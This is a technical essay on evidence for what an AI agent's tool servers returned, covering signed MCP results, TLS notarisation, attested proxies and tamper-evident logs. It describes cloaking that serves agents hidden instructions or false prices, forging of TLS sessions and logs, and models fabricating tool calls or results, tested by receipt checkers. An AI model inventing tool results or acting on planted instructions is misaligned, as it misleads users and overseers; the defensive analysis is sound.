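When signing is rare, the judge can learn more from a signature than from a missing one. Suppose honest providers sign 2 per cent of results and dishonest ones sign 0.1 per cent. A signature then favours honesty by a factor of 20, while a missing one favours dishonesty by a factor of only 1.02.

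A strict rule against unsigned servers would currently exclude some ordinary ones. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that each MCP server publish a signed statement of how sensitive the data it handles may be. The signature doesn't cover the results the server returns. Metere's main example is Google's Gmail server, which publishes no such statement. Enclawed, the agent software company behind the proposal, lets its software connect to the Gmail server anyway, through an extension that limits which of the server's tools the agent can use. That seems sensible, since the missing statement shows only that Google hasn't adopted another company's format.

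### When the supplier normally signs

Now suppose other customers hold 10,000 replies from this supplier, all signed, and the operator produces an unsigned reply with 12.40. The judge knows this supplier's own signing rate, so the overall rate among suppliers no longer matters much.

The missing signature now counts mainly against the operator. A signed reply giving the price as 12.40 would have won the case, so an operator that had one would have shown it. The supplier's software may have failed to sign this one reply, or the operator may have lost the signature. Otherwise, the operator changed the price or invented the whole reply.

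If honest operators lose 5 per cent of the signatures they receive and forgers never have a valid one, a missing signature is 20 times as likely when the result is forged as when it is genuine. But if the operator's software discards the `_meta` field of every result, the signature would be missing either way, so its absence is equally likely in both cases. The judge can test this explanation by looking at the operator's other stored results from the same day. If they all still have their signatures, the operator needs a different explanation for the missing one.

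The judge should compare the disputed reply with replies of the same kind, because a supplier may sign prices but not error messages, or sign on its new server but not on an old one that still answers some customers. To remove doubt, the supplier could publish a dated promise to sign every reply from a particular server. A related email mechanism, DMARC, lets the owner of a domain tell receiving servers what to do with messages that fail checks of their origin.

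An operator could try to make up for a supplier's missing signature by signing its own record, which names the supplier as the source. Farley warns verifiers not to treat such a name as independent support. They need a valid signature from the source itself, checked with a public key that they obtained elsewhere and that the record's signer doesn't control.

Missing receipts in a public log raise the same problem. If an agent's own log contains a call for which no receipt exists, the service may not issue receipts, or a crash or an incomplete search may explain the gap. Figuera's argument that either the agent is lying or the service is colluding is therefore too strong. Elsewhere, Figuera more cautiously calls missing receipts "at best an indirect signal of misbehavior".

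Figuera also sketches a way to make missing receipts more informative. Certain services would issue a signed "heartbeat" receipt every few seconds during a session, whether or not the agent called them, so a gap would be evidence that someone was suppressing receipts. He has not built this, and he notes that an operator could block the heartbeats as well. Sending them directly to the user would partly solve that problem, but an ordinary outage could still cause a gap.

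### Servers that mislead agents on purpose

The operator of a server meant to mislead agents has a reason not to sign its results, since a signature would prove what the server sent. Signatures are therefore least likely on the results that most need them. If customers began to refuse unsigned results, operators of dishonest servers would start signing too, perhaps with a key registered to a company they planned to abandon. The share *d* would then rise along with *h*, and a missing signature would never become as strong a sign of dishonesty as the table suggests.

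Websites can also mislead agents through cloaking, which means serving different content depending on who the visitor is. *A Whole New World* (2025), which describes an attack through web pages that only AI agents see, lists common ways to do it. The server can read the name that the visitor's software gives in its request, compare the visitor's IP address with a list, or test whether the visitor runs JavaScript, which some crawlers don't. It then sends people the normal page and sends agents one with hidden instructions or, in a case like the price dispute, a different price.

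A site has other ways to recognise an agent that disguises its name and address. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared traffic to a live test site from crawlers, human volunteers and agents built with six different frameworks. The researchers recorded request timing, details of the encrypted connection and web headers, and the visitor's behaviour on the page. No single feature was enough to identify an agent, but a classifier using all of them told agents, crawlers and humans apart with 100 per cent accuracy.

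The experiment covered only six frameworks on one test site, and accuracy could well be lower for agents the classifier has never seen. The researchers wanted to help websites stop unwanted scraping, and they didn't measure how many sites deceive agents. But a dishonest shop could use the same method to choose which visitors see a false price.

An investigator who finds a price of 21.40 on the supplier's website in a browser has not refuted the operator, because the server may have sent the agent 12.40. A difference between the two prices would not prove deceit either, because the Model Context Protocol lets a server offer different tools to customers with different permissions, and suppliers often negotiate prices with individual customers. A missing signature would be more suspicious if the same server signed the prices it sent to people's browsers but not those it sent to agents.

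## Proving what a server sent when it does not sign

If the supplier never signs its replies, the operator may still have a recording of the HTTPS connection (a web connection protected by TLS) over which the price arrived. That recording doesn't prove what price the supplier sent. Every such connection begins with a genuine signature from the supplier's server, but the signature doesn't cover the price, and the operator could have written the rest of the recording itself.

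### How an operator could forge a saved session

Suppose the supplier's server really sends 21.40 and the operator wants a record of 12.40:

1. The operator's software connects to the supplier's server, and each side sends the other a fresh public value for agreeing on keys.
2. The server signs its value together with random numbers from this connection. It also sends a certificate that links its signing key to its web address.
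3. Both sides compute the same secret from the exchanged values and derive the same session keys from it.
4. The server encrypts its reply, which contains 21.40, and uses a session key to compute a tag over it.
5. The operator decrypts the reply, changes 21.40 to 12.40, encrypts the new text with the same key and computes a new tag.
6. The operator saves the signed opening from step 2 with the forged reply from step 5 and deletes the real reply.

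An expert who receives this file and the session keys can verify the server's signature, check the tag and decrypt the reply, and every check succeeds. The length is also right, because the two prices have the same number of characters.

The server's signature in a TLS session shows only that someone connected to the supplier. Zhang, Maram and colleagues explain in *DECO* (2019) that the client can forge any data in the session because it shares the authentication keys with the server. Guarnizo and Szalachowski add in *PDFS* (2018) that TLS was never meant to provide non-repudiation. TLSNotary, an open-source project that tries to solve this problem without the server's help, says in *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) that a session the client ran alone is exactly as convincing as a screenshot.

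### Changing the server

The most direct solution is to make TLS itself produce signatures. *TLS-N* (Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues, 2018) proposes a standard way for servers to do this, so that people could share what they saw online and prove where it came from. The supplier would run modified TLS software, and the operator would get a proof that anyone could check. A judge would have to trust only the supplier's key, as with a signed reply.

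Guarnizo and Szalachowski agree that TLS-N needs no new trusted party, but object that it requires changes to TLS software and that its output is hard for other programs to process. Zhang and colleagues object more fundamentally to any scheme that needs the server's cooperation, because the server can then decide what its customers may prove. A supplier that doesn't want to sign prices has no more reason to install TLS-N than to sign them. An earlier IETF draft that would have added non-repudiation to TLS expired without becoming a standard.

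PDFS, Guarnizo and Szalachowski's own design, does not change TLS. The provider publishes its data in a hash tree and stores each new root on a blockchain. It also signs a description of the service with the key from its TLS certificate, so customers don't need to establish who owns a new key. A customer can also submit a query through the blockchain, where everyone can see whether the provider ignores it. But the provider publishes its entries at a public web address, so the design suits a public price list better than prices that a supplier negotiates with each customer.

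### Splitting the keys with a notary

TLSNotary and DECO work with ordinary servers. A third party, the notary, joins the operator's side of the connection and helps create the session keys, so the operator doesn't hold the complete keys while the reply is arriving.

In a normal connection, the client picks a secret number *c* and sends *C* = *c*·*G*, where *G* is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. The server picks *s* and sends *S* = *s*·*G*. Both can then compute the shared secret, because *c*·*S* = *s*·*C*, but an eavesdropper who sees only *C* and *S* cannot compute it.

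With a notary, the operator picks *c* and the notary picks *n*. The operator sends the server the sum *C* + *N*, where *N* = *n*·*G*, and the server treats this as one client's value:

*s*·(*C* + *N*) = *c*·*S* + *n*·*S*

The operator can compute only *c*·*S*, and the notary only *n*·*S*. They then derive the session keys by two-party computation, which lets them calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) describes garbled circuits as one method. One party writes the calculation as a network of logic gates, replaces every 0 and 1 with a random label, and encrypts each gate's outputs. The other party can then run the network without learning what the labels mean.

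At the end, the operator and the notary each have a random-looking share of each key. They use their shares to encrypt the request together, and the supplier's server receives an ordinary TLS message.

The order of the next steps prevents the forgery. According to TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase*, the notary withholds its shares during the session. Before the notary releases them, the operator must send a commitment to the encrypted reply:

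| Step | What the operator has | Can it put 12.40 in the reply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The encrypted reply arrives | Its own key shares and a reply it can't read | No, it can't compute a valid tag |
| The operator sends its commitment | The same | No, for the same reason |
| The notary releases its shares | The complete keys | It can forge a reply, but the forgery won't match the commitment |
| The notary signs the commitment | A readable reply and the notary's signature | Only with the notary's help |

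If the notary released its key shares before the operator committed to the reply, the operator could forge a reply and commit to that instead. The operator also has to commit to its own key shares, because AES-GCM, the usual encryption method in TLS, lets someone who knows the key find another key that decrypts the same bytes to different text and still passes the tag check.

The operator receives what TLSNotary calls an attestation, the notary's signed statement that it took part in a genuine session and that these commitments fix what the two sides exchanged. The notary doesn't need to know which server was involved. The operator can later show the judge the supplier's certificate and the server's signature on *S*, and the judge can check that the notary's statement contains the same *S*. If it does, the server's signature, which proved little in the saved session, links the reply to the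 supplier.

If the MCP server runs on the operator's own machine, the operator has to notarise the server's connection to the supplier's API. Notarising the connection between the MCP client and the local server would show only what one of the operator's programs sent to another.

### Showing part of a reply

The operator's request usually contains a password or API key, and the reply may contain other customers' data or confidential terms. TLSNotary and DECO let the operator reveal some of the text and hide the rest. The operator adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the revealed text is part of the committed text without revealing anything else.

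Proving what a server sent can take a lot of computation when the server does not sign it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a direct proof about one TLS record would have to cover 1,024 runs of the encryption algorithm AES. They reduce this to three by using the structure of CBC-HMAC, an older encryption method, but TLS 1.3, the current version, no longer supports it.

An excerpt can also mislead. Suppose the supplier's reply lists both of its prices:

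```
{"prices": [
  {"min_quantity": 1,    "unit_price_eur": 21.40},
  {"min_quantity": 1000, "unit_price_eur": 12.40}
]}
```

The operator could reveal only `"unit_price_eur": 12.40` and hide the rest of the reply. The proof would be valid, because the supplier did send those characters. Zhang and colleagues call this a context-integrity attack. They prevent it by making the operator also prove where the excerpt appears in the reply's structure, without processing the whole reply inside the proof. In a dispute over a price, a judge could instead insist on seeing the full reply.

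DECO also keeps the operator from misrepresenting its request. The verifier, who plays the notary's role, writes a template for the query and leaves blank only what must stay secret, such as the API key. The operator then has to prove that it filled in this template, so it can't ask about 1,000 units and claim to have asked about 400. One application that Zhang and colleagues built lets a buyer support a complaint of price discrimination.

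### A notary that forwards the traffic

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a new, faster method in which the operator holds the complete keys from the start, but all of its traffic passes through the notary. The notary connects to the supplier, forwards the encrypted messages in both directions and keeps a copy that it can't read. The operator can still write a fake reply containing 12.40, but the notary already has the encrypted version of the real one.

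The operator then has to prove that it is decrypting the notary's copy with the right keys. A TLS handshake ends with two "Finished" messages, which depend on the session's secret and on everything the two sides have sent so far. The operator proves in zero knowledge that it knows a secret that produces the Finished messages in the notary's copy. That secret also determines the session keys, so the operator can't substitute a key that would turn the recorded bytes into a different price.

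A judge now has to trust both the notary and the path between the notary and the supplier. TLSNotary warns that an attacker who controls this path, for example by tampering with the internet's address system, could redirect the connection. The danger is greatest if the attacker works with the operator, because the attacker could let the real server complete the handshake and then replace its reply with one that the operator had encrypted with the session keys. The notary would record 12.40 as a valid reply.

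### A proxy on attested hardware

The proxy can also read the traffic itself. The operator sends its request to a program running in attested hardware, which connects to the supplier over TLS, receives the reply, and signs both the request and the reply. A judge checks the processor's attestation of which program ran, then the program's signature on the reply. The judge has to trust the supplier, the hardware maker and the published program, but doesn't need a notary or a zero-knowledge proof.

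Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, recently moved its payment checks to hardware of this kind at Amazon. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) reports that this cut the time for a check from about 30 seconds to less than one. TLSNotary offers a competing method and says it isn't neutral, but it accepts that the move made false payments harder to sign. Peer alone used to hold the signing key. Now the hardware releases the key only to a program that Amazon's attestation has identified, so a forger would have to defeat Amazon's protections.

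TLSNotary's main objection is about privacy, because the hardware now decrypts the user's login details, which previously went only to the payment service. TLSNotary also points out that matching a program's hash doesn't establish that the program is trustworthy. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that hash. Peer had promised to publish its code but had not yet done so.

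In the price dispute, the judge or the judge's expert has to do this checking. An operator could run a proxy that changes 21.40 to 12.40 in every reply, and the hardware would correctly attest that this program ran.

The judge also needs to know that the machine isn't in the operator's own office. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) proposes "Proof of Cloud", a cryptographic proof that the machine is in a data centre run by an identifiable company.

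Privacy matters less for public data. Grigor and colleagues recommend attested proxies for information such as market prices, and notarised connections for calls that contain secrets. A purchasing agent's price query would usually contain a secret, because it includes the API key for the operator's account.

### How much time the proof takes

DECO was slow in the first measurements, which Zhang and colleagues made in 2019 using TLS 1.2 over a wide-area network. The handshake took 2.85 seconds, the jointly encrypted query took another 2.52, and the zero-knowledge proofs for their three applications took 3 to 13 seconds more.

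TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives newer figures for its two methods. The test used a fast desktop computer and simulated three kinds of connection, whose speeds and delays TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) lists. Each request was 1 KB and each reply 2 KB, and the times are averages of ten runs:

| Connection | Notary holds key shares | Notary forwards traffic |
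| --- | --- | --- |
| Cable (20 Mbit/s, 20 ms) | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G (30 Mbit/s, 30 ms) | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre (100 Mbit/s, 15 ms) | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

Splitting the keys is slower mainly because the operator's side has to upload about 30 MB of encrypted circuits before the connection to the server starts. This takes about 52 seconds at 5 Mbit/s, but only about one second at 1 Gbit/s. An agent in a data centre would therefore wait much less than someone at home on cable, but it would still upload about 30 GB a day if it notarised 1,000 small price queries daily.

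Distance between the operator and the notary also adds time, because they exchange about 40 rounds of messages. With a delay of 200 milliseconds per round trip, TLSNotary measured 13.3 seconds with split keys and 6.2 seconds in proxy mode. The operator can reduce this time by picking a nearby notary.

Grigor and colleagues measured the calls that an agent makes to its model. They used rented Google machines and notaries about 5 milliseconds away, with a request of 500 bytes and a reply of 1 KB. These are the average times in seconds for a single message, with notarised times for both the first and the 32nd message of a conversation:

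| Model | Direct | Attested proxy | Notarised, 1st | Notarised, 32nd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The attested proxy added at most 18 per cent to the duration of a direct call. Grigor and colleagues report that notarised calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones. That fits the first message well, but by the 32nd, calls to four of the five models took more than three times as long, and calls to Ministral 3B took almost eight times as long. The slowdown occurs because an agent resends the whole conversation with every request, so the text to notarise keeps growing. It isn't caused by the model's size.

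A price query doesn't grow like this, so the first message is a better guide to how much time notarising a tool result would add. Notarisation added 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to that message. This would be a large increase for an API that normally answers in a tenth of a second, but it would hardly matter for an agent about to spend several thousand euros.

These times depend on preparing connections in advance. While one call is running, the software sets up the next notarised connection in the background, with room for a longer conversation. When Grigor and colleagues instead sent everything through one long connection, setup for six messages took 9.8 seconds rather than about 1.5, and the notary could handle no more than six messages.

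Their trading agent, VeriTrade, uses the attested proxy only for public data: prices from CoinGecko and signs of market sentiment from Polymarket, a betting site. It notarises its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 because they contain an API key and perhaps a private trading strategy. Over 20 runs, a trading decision took an average of 5.8 seconds when the model call was notarised and 4.2 seconds when it went through the attested proxy. Grigor and colleagues considered the extra 1.6 seconds acceptable for an agent that trades only periodically. Both methods are too slow for an agent that has to react to prices within a second.

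### When the notary helps the operator

The operator and the notary together hold the complete keys. If they collude, they can forge a reply before committing to it, or the notary can sign a statement about a connection that never took place. The attestation would look the same as an honest one. The mathematics ensures that an excerpt matches the commitment and the hidden parts stay hidden, but an outsider can't use it to verify that the notary was honest.

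A notarised connection therefore fully convinces only the person who acted as notary. If the user is online while the agent works, the user's own computer can act as notary, which assures the user that the operator didn't invent the reply. A judge can't be sure of this, because the user and the operator could have agreed to blame the supplier and share the money.

A notary run by the operator can't provide credible evidence against the supplier. Grigor and colleagues ran two of their three notaries themselves, which is fine for measuring speed, but an operator that did the same would be vouching for itself. The operator and the supplier should agree on a notary before any dispute. If they don't, the operator can at least name the notary's key in advance, as VET's public description of an agent does, so that it can't choose a dishonest notary later.

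TLSNotary suggests using several independent notaries and accepting a result only if enough of them agree. Suppose an operator has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting any one notary, independently of the others. If a judge requires two of three to agree, the operator has a 0.7 per cent chance of succeeding. If all three must agree, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,000, but one offline notary can then prevent an honest operator from getting a proof. The real chances are probably higher, because notaries that run the same software in the same country may fail together.

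Each of the three notaries takes part in a separate connection, so the operator would have to ask the supplier for the price three times, and the price could change between requests. Using several notaries works only for requests that are safe to repeat. If an agent placed its order through all three, it might order three times and buy 1,200 units in total.

Several parties could instead share the notary's role within one connection, so that none of them could sign alone. Grigor and colleagues list this as one way to set up a notary, but the TLSNotary project, whose software they used, says it isn't practical yet.

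Running the notary's software in attested hardware is practical. An operator would then have to break the hardware or get a false program accepted. Unlike an attested proxy, the notary still couldn't read the messages. In Grigor and colleagues' test, using attested hardware increased the total time for 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds, about 12 per cent. This setup seems a good choice for an operator that can't find a notary the supplier trusts.

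A thief could also steal an honest notary's signing key and produce false attestations. The remedies are the same as for a supplier's stolen key, especially an independent timestamp showing that an attestation was made before the theft.

### Servers and replies that don't fit

In proxy mode, some servers may refuse a notarised connection because it comes from the notary's internet address instead of the operator's. Many websites block data-centre addresses to keep out bots, and a supplier that accepts queries only from its customers' registered addresses would block the notary too. The operator could send the traffic through someone's home connection, but the judge would then have to trust another party on the path. With split keys, the operator connects directly, and according to TLSNotary the server can't distinguish this from an ordinary connection.

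Slow connections can also fail because the server times out. TACEO, a company that develops software for joint computation, says servers usually allow 8 to 30 seconds for the handshake. To avoid timeouts, TLSNotary (2025) has the operator and notary do as much of the work as possible before they contact the server. The operator's software therefore needs either advance notice of a call or a reserve of prepared connections.

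Support for TLS 1.3 is also incomplete. *Commitments and zero-knowledge attestations over TLS 1.3*, a paper from the browser company Brave, proposes a new protocol and says that no earlier one explicitly provides secure support for TLS 1.3. Zhang and colleagues, however, say that DECO works with both TLS 1.2 and 1.3. PSE, a research group that works on TLSNotary, lists TLS 1.3 support as paused on its roadmap. If a supplier's server accepts only TLS 1.3, the operator can't use TLSNotary.

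Long texts cause the most trouble for agents. The public notary in Grigor and colleagues' test allowed 4 KB of requests and 16 KB of replies per session, and their own notaries allowed 64 KB each way. The 6,000-character data sheet would fit within either reply limit. The 25,013-token result that Claude Code refused would exceed both, because it comes to roughly 100 KB at about four characters per token.

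TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) describes a faster way to prove long replies. An operator willing to reveal the whole reply can give the notary the key for messages from the server, and then no longer needs a zero-knowledge proof about the text. The size of the reply then hardly affects the time needed. TLS uses separate keys for the two directions, so the API key in the request stays secret. This method suits a price query well, because the reply contains nothing that the operator would hide from a judge.

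It helps less with calls to a model, where the long text is in the request, next to the API key. Grigor and colleagues suggest that agents summarise older parts of the conversation to keep it short. But if a summary dropped the minimum quantity, the operator would have strong proof of what the model read, while the model would have missed that information because the text was shortened for the proof.

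Some servers send a long reply in pieces so that the client can start reading early. With split keys and the settings in TLSNotary's tests, the operator can't decrypt anything until the whole reply has arrived. If the server kept the connection open for further updates, the operator would have to close it before reading any of them. In proxy mode, the operator holds the keys and can read each piece immediately, then produce the proof.

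### Only the calls the operator notarised

The operator decides which calls to notarise and which proofs to show, so it can select a favourable reply just as it can with signed results. The notary can't expose this if it doesn't know which servers the operator contacted. In proxy mode, the notary knows which servers it connects the operator to, so it could sign a daily count of the operator's connections to the supplier. The operator could still make other connections without the notary.

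The supplier gets no protection unless the operator cooperates. If the operator notarised a reply quoting a price of 21.40, it can prove that its software received that price, which a supplier's own signature can't prove. But the operator holds the proof and has no reason to show it. The supplier could require every order to include a notarised copy of the price it is based on, though signing its prices would be far simpler.

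The user is in a better position to insist on proof. A contract could say that the agent may not spend more than 1,000 euros without a notarised price, and that a missing proof counts against the operator. The operator would then have to pay for a proof on every order above that amount, although very few such orders lead to a dispute.

TLSNotary explains that the notary has to be in the session while it happens, and that no later cryptography can make up for its absence. Once the operator has held the complete keys with no outside record of the encrypted traffic, it could have written any reply itself. Repeating the query with a notary would prove only the supplier's price at the time of the new query. If the operator saved an ordinary HTTPS session on the day of the order and did not think about proof until the invoice for 8,560 euros arrived, it has only its own log as evidence.

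## What an operator's own log can prove

Suppose the agent asked for the price at 11:58 on 1 October and ordered seconds later. The supplier signed nothing, no notary took part, and the invoice for 8,560 euros arrives on 22 October. The operator's log records that the supplier returned 21.40, so the model misread the price. A dishonest operator would prefer a log with 12.40 in it.

An ordinary log is a text file or database table that the operator's software adds to as it runs. Anyone with administrator rights can change a recorded value from 21.40 to 12.40, delete the entry, or add a call that never happened, with any date. A judge therefore has no more reason to trust such a log than to trust the operator's word.

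### Linking the entries

In a hash chain, the software stores a hash with each entry, and that hash also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two values, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. This is the operator's log, with made-up hashes of four characters instead of 64:

| i | Entry | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 says 12.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
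| 1 | 11:58:02 asked for unit price, 400 units | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | 11:58:03 received 21.40 | c41e | 88d2 |
| 3 | 11:58:09 ordered 400 units at 12.40 | 07b5 | e6f0 |

If an employee changes only the price in entry 2, anyone who checks the chain will compute 88d2 where the log has c41e. If the employee replaces that hash too, the check fails at entry 3, because entry 3's hash covers entry 2's hash. But the employee can then replace entry 3's hash, 07b5, with e6f0, and the whole chain passes. A laptop can do this for a million entries in a few seconds.

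The chain therefore exposes someone who edits a line and doesn't or can't recompute the rest. It doesn't stop an operator that holds the whole log, who can delete a day's entries and recompute the hashes without leaving an inconsistency. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes this limitation in a Python package by Brian Kuan that chains an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that controls what agents may do, likewise says that only an outside copy of the latest hash can reveal a rewrite of its entire log. Signing each entry doesn't help, because the operator can sign the new version with the same key.

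### Keys that the machine erases

In the 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a log to survive a break-in on the machine that keeps it. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, they give the logging machine a secret key, A(1), that a trusted machine elsewhere also holds. The logging machine uses A(1) to compute an authentication tag over the first hash in the chain. It then computes A(2) = H(A(1)), erases A(1), and uses A(2) for the next entry.

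An intruder who breaks in after entry 2 finds only A(3). The intruder can't run the hash function backwards to get A(2), and so can't make a valid tag for a changed entry 2. The trusted machine can compute all the keys from A(1) and check every tag, so it can detect any rewrite of entries logged before the break-in.

The intruder still controls every later entry and can also delete old ones, although the trusted machine will detect the deletion. Schneier and Kelsey say that no cryptography can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires a medium nobody can erase, such as paper, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

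The scheme fails from the start against a dishonest operator, who can copy A(1) before the machine erases it. In a mailing-list reply, *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. (2006) quotes Kelsey's own caveat that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

### Giving the latest hash to a witness

The operator can limit its ability to rewrite the log by giving the latest hash to a witness, a party outside its control. At noon on 1 October, its software sends the witness the number of entries, 3, and the last hash, 07b5. If the operator changes entry 2 on 22 October, its chain ends in e6f0, which doesn't match the witness's hash. Any other change to the first three entries would also cause a mismatch. The witness doesn't see the entries, so it doesn't learn the price.

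The witness also exposes an operator that cuts off the end of the log, which the chain alone can't detect. Farley, whose Acta draft uses chained receipts, warns that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. Without a signed outside record like the witness's, his draft lets a verifier report only that the receipts are unaltered, not that they are complete. The outside record must also be kept where the operator can't rewrite it. Kuan hopes to fund his package by hosting a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but it's sound because a witness run by the operator gives no one else a reason to trust the log.

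The operator could rewrite the whole log until noon. If the witness collected hashes only at midnight, an operator that noticed its agent's mistake at lunch would have until midnight to change the log. The safest time to send the hash is after entry 2 and before the order.

### One history or several

A trusted timestamp on the latest hash is simpler, because nobody has to keep track of the log. It also prevents the operator from writing an entry on 22 October and dating it 1 October.

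But a time-stamping authority will stamp any hash. At noon on 1 October, the operator could prepare two logs, one recording 21.40 and the other 12.40, and have both stamped. When the invoice arrives, the operator can show the judge whichever log is more useful and delete the other. The timestamp is genuine, but the judge never learns about the second log.

Farley's draft has no remedy for an operator that shows each verifier a different chain. A witness that accepts only one history from each operator prevents this, unless the operator gives a different history to a second witness. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for this case, in which nobody trusts the log's keeper. The keeper publishes a signed commitment to the whole log after each new entry. Auditors collect these commitments from different places and, for any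 two, can demand proof that the later log contains everything in the earlier one, unchanged. The keeper can't produce this proof if the two commitments come from conflicting versions of the log.

With a hash chain, the keeper might have to send 800 MB to prove that one entry is in a log of 80 million. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree, as transparency logs do, and their prototype needs only 3 KB. They stress that this works only if someone checks, because a keeper who knows that nobody will audit an entry can change it without being caught.

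If the operator publishes hashes of two versions of its log to a transparency log, everyone can see both, but they also have to know that both came from the same operator. The contract with the supplier or the user should therefore name the transparency log and the operator's key before the first order. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a similar rule in a design that publishes hashes on a blockchain. The operator announces its identity in advance, and if that identity commits to two versions of the same part of the log, the first one counts and the second is evidence of misbehaviour.

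For a company's internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. Parties that have already agreed on an auditor may find a transparency log or a time-stamping authority cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A public blockchain is justified when the parties have not agreed on an auditor.

### False entries and missing ones

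If an entry matches a commitment from noon on 1 October, the entry existed at noon. The operator can't have invented it after the invoice arrived. But the commitment doesn't show that the entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every call.

Suppose the server sends 21.40 and the operator's software writes "received 12.40" in the log a second later. The witness then stores the hash of this false entry, and every later check succeeds. This could be an honest mistake, for example if the software logs the wrong field of the reply.

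To log a false price on purpose, the operator would need a reason to lie before anyone had complained. That makes deliberate fraud less likely, but the operator could automate it. The software has both the price it received and the price in the model's order, so the operator could program it to log the order's price whenever the two differ. This would hide the model's mistakes within milliseconds, and nobody would have to foresee a particular dispute.

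The operator can also leave a call out of the log. Suppose the agent asks for the price twice and receives 21.40 from one of the supplier's machines, then 12.40 from another. If the software logs only the second call, the entry is true, but the log omits the higher price. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites an international auditing standard that distinguishes occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. Zhao notes that no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

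Numbering the calls can help reveal whether any were removed from the log. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which separate recording programs number everything that passes through five points, including tool calls and calls to the model. A removed call leaves a gap in the numbers, but a call that bypasses these points never gets a number. For instance, an agent that can run shell commands could contact the supplier without using its normal tool. The numbers also prove little if the operator can change the program that assigns them, so *HANSARD* keeps the recorders' signing keys in attested hardware.

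In Crosby and Wallach's design, many clients send events to the log's keeper, and each client can check that its own event is in the log. An operator's own log lacks this safeguard. In the price dispute, the operator both makes the events and keeps the log, so nobody outside can notice at 11:58 that an entry is false or missing.

A commitment also doesn't oblige the operator to keep the log. After a real or pretended disk failure, the witness can confirm there were three entries, but nobody can read them. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore advise the parties to arrange separately who stores the contents and who may see them.

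### Catching a model that invents results

Several systems sign receipts inside the operator's own infrastructure, and they are useful against different opponents. NABAOS, the system behind the shared-key receipts in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, is useful against the model itself. It instructs the model to label the claims in its answer and cite the receipt that supports each one. If the receipt shows that the supplier quoted 21.40 but the model tells the user 12.40, a checking program flags the claim.

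Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 synthetic answers based on simulated tool results, in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. He inserted an error into 1,200 of them and left 600 correct. There were six kinds of error, each in 200 answers:

| Inserted error | Share caught |
| --- | --- |
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a price | 89.1% |
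| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as the tool's output | 82.3% |
| A web source that the model never fetched | 78.4% |

The paper reports that NABAOS caught 91 per cent of the errors overall, wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the correct answers, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best other method tested caught 68 per cent. However, the six kinds of error were equally common, so the rates in the table imply 87 per cent overall, not 91. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Basu also cautions that real errors may differ from the ones he inserted or be subtler.

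Each receipt stores the price and other facts that the software extracted from the result, but the authentication code, as printed in the paper, covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the time, and the hashes of the input and output. Someone who could edit stored receipts could therefore change the extracted price without knowing the key. The checker would have to go back to the raw result and hash it to notice the change.

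### Keeping the key from an intruder

NABAOS assumes that nobody steals the key. If the signing program runs inside the agent's process, malicious code in that process could read the key and forge receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing program into a separate proxy between the agent and its tool servers. The proxy removes the key from the settings it passes on when it starts a tool server, so a compromised server can't find it there.

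Each receipt also records whether the call succeeded, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the request before running it, or the server crashed. This would help an honest operator whose agent used an old price because the supplier's server had failed. In a test with ten calls of each kind, all 40 receipts passed verification and no key leaked. The log rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell altered.

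Like NABAOS, Epistemic Guard compares the model's answers with the receipts, but it checks only claims to have completed an action. It classified 93.2 per cent of 250 prepared examples correctly. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound answers.

The proxy can record only the calls that pass through it, so the agent must not have a shell or another way to reach the internet. If untrusted code runs on the same machine, the proxy also needs its own user account or container to protect a key stored on disk. Maxwell assumes that the machine's operating system and the software that starts the proxy are trustworthy, but the operator controls both.

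A dishonest operator could get a false receipt without touching the key, by writing a small server that always returns 12.40 and connecting the proxy to it instead of the supplier's server. The proxy would then sign a genuine receipt for the false price. Maxwell acknowledges that a server that returns false data produces a validly signed false receipt.

### Recording which rules applied

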